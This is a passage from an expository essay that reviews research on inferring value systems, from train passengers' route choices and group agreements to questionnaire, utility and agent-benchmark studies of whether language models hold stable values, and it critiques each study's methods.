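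The observer could discover this by asking them to compare the trains by speed alone. But *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) shows that even full agreement on such comparisons may not be enough. In its example, one option scores 1 by the first value and 0 by the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.3 by both. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 rank the options in that order. If the third option scored 0.7 by the second value, each value taken alone would still rank the three options as before, but no weights could produce the overall ranking, because ranking the first option above the second requires a larger first weight, while ranking the second above the third requires a larger second weight. The weights depend on the distances between scores, which comparisons by a single value don't reveal.

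### Learning the priorities of train passengers

The main data in that study come from 388 real people in Switzerland. Each stated a preference between two train routes nine times, which makes 3,492 choices. The survey described each route by its travel time, cost, number of changes and interval between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

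Their method first compares each pair of routes on each value separately. The researchers made these comparisons themselves instead of asking the passengers. They rated the quicker route better on time and the cheaper one better on cost. They rated a route better on comfort if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28% of the pairs, neither route had both advantages, so the researchers used the program to determine which was more comfortable.

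Next, a small neural network for each value learns to turn a route's features into a score. If two routes score a and b, the program calculates the probability that the first is better by that value as eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so a score 1 point higher gives a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the networks so that their scores match the comparisons, and in this study the scores matched all of them. Together the three networks form the grounding function.

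The program then computes a weighted sum of the three scores and uses the same formula to predict which route a passenger will choose. It searches for the weights that make the actual choices most probable.

Nine choices give little information about one person's weights, so the program pools passengers who choose alike. It assigns each passenger to the group whose weights best reproduce that passenger's choices, adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit the members' choices, and repeats. If the grounding starts to contradict the original comparisons, a growing penalty pushes it back. Occasional random changes, such as adding or removing a group, help the program escape poor solutions.

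With everyone in one group, the model reproduced 80.7% of the choices. Two groups raised this to 81.5% and three to 84.5%. Larger numbers of groups fitted better still, but the groups became harder to tell apart. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues settled on three, although two did best on their own index, which rewards groups that fit their members and disagree with one another. These are the averages from ten runs with three groups:

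| Main value | Passengers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The program had no data on why people were travelling, yet business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of all passengers. That is about 20 people, where one would expect eight. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group and 8% of all passengers, but the cost group had only 38 people, so the difference is between six shoppers and an expected three.

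The weights on comfort are harder to believe. In the model with one group, comfort had a weight of 0.99. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect the weight is this high because the program could define comfort freely in 28% of the pairs. It could then score a route as comfortable because passengers had chosen it. As with the graduate's jobs, the weights also depend on the scale of the scores, which the comparisons don't determine. Since all the groups share a grounding, the table can show that one group gives cost more importance than another does, but not that most Swiss passengers care more about comfort than about money.

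The share of choices reproduced by a single group fell to 75.0% when the researchers fixed the grounding before looking for weights. It rose to 96.4% when they ignored the values and trained a network to predict choices directly from the features. They infer that people's preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of three simple values. That is probably true, but the percentages appear to describe choices the programs were trained on, and the less constrained network may have memorised more of them.

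Later work applies similar methods to sequences of actions, so far with simulated agents. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a firefighting scenario and a road network inspired by Shanghai's. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups with shared priorities in two synthetic environments. Researchers know the simulated agents' true weights, so they can check whether a method recovers them. But these agents follow a weighted sum because someone programmed them to, so recovering their weights doesn't show that people also choose by a weighted sum.

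The first of these papers also points out that inferring rewards from behaviour is generally difficult because many different rewards can explain the same actions. In the extreme case, a reward that is equal for every action fits anything an agent does.

### Agents who won't accept a shared value system

People grouped by similar priorities may not accept the group's priorities as their own. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) give each agent a limit on how far it is willing to move from its starting position, which consists of its value weights and its judgement of how well each option satisfies each value. The program links two agents if the differences between them are within both agents' limits. Linked agents gradually move towards each other, while a weakening pull draws each back towards its original position. A link breaks if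 the two end up too far apart. Agents that remain connected converge on a shared value system, while an agent that refuses to move at all keeps its own.

The more important a value is to an agent, the more strongly the agent resists changing it. The penalty for changing a value's weight is calculated by dividing the change by one minus the original weight, then squaring the result. Changing a weight of 0.6 by 0.1 therefore has a penalty of (0.1/0.4)² = 0.0625, four times the penalty for changing a weight of 0.2 by the same amount.

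Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method on 876 participants in a consultation about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Earlier researchers had estimated how these people ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination. With the strictest limits, the program formed 45 groups, many containing one person. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. Of the eight groups, one most favoured making the municipality a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country, and another liked that policy least.

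They also applied it to 36 European countries, which formed eleven groups, two groups or one, depending on the limits. When there were two groups, one gave more weight to religiosity and consisted mainly of Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal. The other consisted mainly of Western European countries and gave more weight to permissiveness. A country's weight on religiosity was the proportion of its people who called religion important in their lives, so it measured how many people held that value rather than how strongly they held it.

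The researchers chose all these limits from the distances between participants and did not ask anyone how far they would compromise. The results therefore show how the number of groups depends on willingness to move, not how many agreements the Dutch participants would reach. The limits also do not fully protect reluctant agents, because the program applies them to the distance between two agents' current positions. For example, five agents at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, each with a limit of 1.5, would gradually converge on 2, so the agents at the two ends would move further than their limits were meant to allow.

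### Giving language models a values questionnaire

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of human writing and is usually then trained on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody enters a list of weighted values, so researchers who want to know whether a model has priorities must infer them, as they do with people.

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave Schwartz's 57-item portrait questionnaire to six models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, and two versions each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They repeated it 300 times with each of several kinds of instruction. With only the ordinary instructions, a model tended either to give almost identical answers every time or to give contradictory answers to items about the same value. They concluded that one can't treat a language model as an individual with a coherent set of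 priorities.

The results changed when the researchers told a model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The model then gave high ratings to neighbouring values on the value circle and low ratings to opposite ones, although the instruction didn't mention them. The circle appeared across all the imagined people. The mismatch with the human map fell from 0.87 to 0.11 for Gemini Pro with randomness at its lowest setting, and from 0.92 to 0.23 for GPT-4.

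This is good evidence that the models had learned which values go together in people, but poor evidence that they held any of those values, since the same model could answer as someone who loves rules or as someone who loves adventure. The study by Maio and colleagues raises a similar doubt, because its students may have ranked values as they imagined other people would.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, credit models with values of their own. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, using 625 scenarios, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models formed a tight cluster at the edge of the human range. Most were further from the most similar country than any two countries were from each other. The answers of 11 of 21 representative models also varied less than those of any national group. This lower variation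 is less surprising given that each model's answers came from one model answering repeatedly, while each nation's came from many people. One person who took the survey many times would also give less varied answers than a nation.

Schwartz's list may not be the best one for language models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five factors from models' own text. Some resembled human values. Social responsibility, for example, correlated at .65 with benevolence. But rationality had no correlation above .5 with any of Schwartz's values.

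### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They fitted each model's utility for every outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time.

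Larger models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. In the terms used here, they found consistent preferences, but a ranking of 500 outcomes doesn't show which general standards, if any, produced it.

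One objection is that models' answers can depend on which option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked option A would appear indifferent between the two outcomes. Pooling keeps order effects from distorting the ranking, but it also hides how large they are.

Changes in content are a bigger problem. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied some of the same statements to make 100 "ladders", in which the main consideration gets steadily stronger. For instance, a model that likes a small donation to a hospital should choose a large one over other options at least as often as it chooses the small one. The models were less coherent by this test than the earlier work had suggested, and whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than its size. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank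 countries differently in different deployment contexts.

Defenders of stable values can reply, as they did about people, that different values apply in a new setting. This is reasonable when the setting gives the model a new role or new information, but not for the ladders, where the relevant consideration is always present and only its strength changes.

### Whether the preferences affect anything else

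A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked but ignore that ranking the rest of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities for outcomes such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Other models judged the texts in pairs without being told which outcome was at stake.

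| Difference between the two instructions | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, or "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, even with 8,400 pairs of texts. The others show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. But the quality of work does not always reveal values. A conscientious translator would work equally well for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, and developers train models to be useful whatever the cause. The models also did worse work for harmful causes, which suggests that some of their priorities limit what they will help with rather than act as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study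 by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

Researchers have also inferred values directly from behaviour. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models usually favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security on questionnaires, but often show different values in open-ended conversation. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It tested 14 models on 4,335 tasks, each containing an unstated conflict between two values. Another model scored the agent's actions against a checklist that psychologists had reviewed.

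The agents had broadly similar priorities. On Schwartz's values they scored highest for security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49), and lowest for hedonism (4.96), stimulation (5.00) and benevolence (5.23). Benevolence usually ranks first in questionnaires given to people, and it ranked near the top for most of the models in Rozen and colleagues' study. The agents' low score for benevolence is hard to reconcile with their 7.54 for family loyalty, the highest score on a different list of values. The scores may depend a good deal on how the benchmark turns each label into tasks, which is another example of the grounding problem.

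Dong and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks. The models' priorities differed clearly between the two formats. Priorities also changed with the harness, the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Conformity was seventh among Claude Sonnet 4.6's priorities in a simple harness and second in one called OpenClaw.

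Dong and colleagues don't establish their claim that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model family. They compare changes in single values between harnesses, which often exceeded one point, with differences between models' averages over many values, which were at most 1.25 points. Averages naturally vary less than single values. In the simple harness, models' scores for one value, scientific understanding, ranged from 3.7 to 8.2.

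They also tried to reorder five moral values in three models. When they put the new order in the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values took the intended rank, compared with 1 expected by chance. When they put it in a "skill", a set of instructions that the harness supplies, the average rose to 3.7 with each model in its best harness, and GPT-5.4 matched the whole order. An operator can therefore change a model's working priorities considerably without retraining it.

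### Imitation, function or both

Mazeika and colleagues ask whether models merely repeat opinions or have value systems that shape their decisions. A consistent ranking can't settle this, because people's answers are also fairly consistent, and a model that imitated them well would be consistent too. Rozen and colleagues show that models are very good at such imitation.

A learned imitation can work as a value system. A child may first call stealing wrong because her parents do, and later leave a neighbour's money alone even when nobody is watching. The standard guides her regardless of where she got it. In the functional sense, a model has a value system if the same priorities guide its choices in new situations, irrelevant changes don't affect those priorities, and altering them changes what it does.

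There is some evidence that models keep the same priorities from one setting to another. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its utilities matched those of a citizens' assembly, and the change reduced its political bias and carried over to new scenarios. Dong and colleagues' agents showed similar priorities in tasks that never mentioned a conflict of values. The broken ladders, the incentives that had no effect, and the results that differed between questions, tasks and harnesses are evidence against such transfer. Models seem to have priorities within a particular setting, but the case that they keep the same ones across settings is much weaker. People's priorities also predict their conduct only modestly, so weak transfer alone would not be a reason to deny that models have values.

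How far these results show that a model has values depends on what valuing is. On Bratman's policy account, stable conduct across many tasks would be strong evidence of valuing. Scheffler's account also requires emotions, which none of these studies tests for. A consistent ranking also doesn't show that a model is conscious, since Lorini's two robots rank states by their values using only a few lines of logic.
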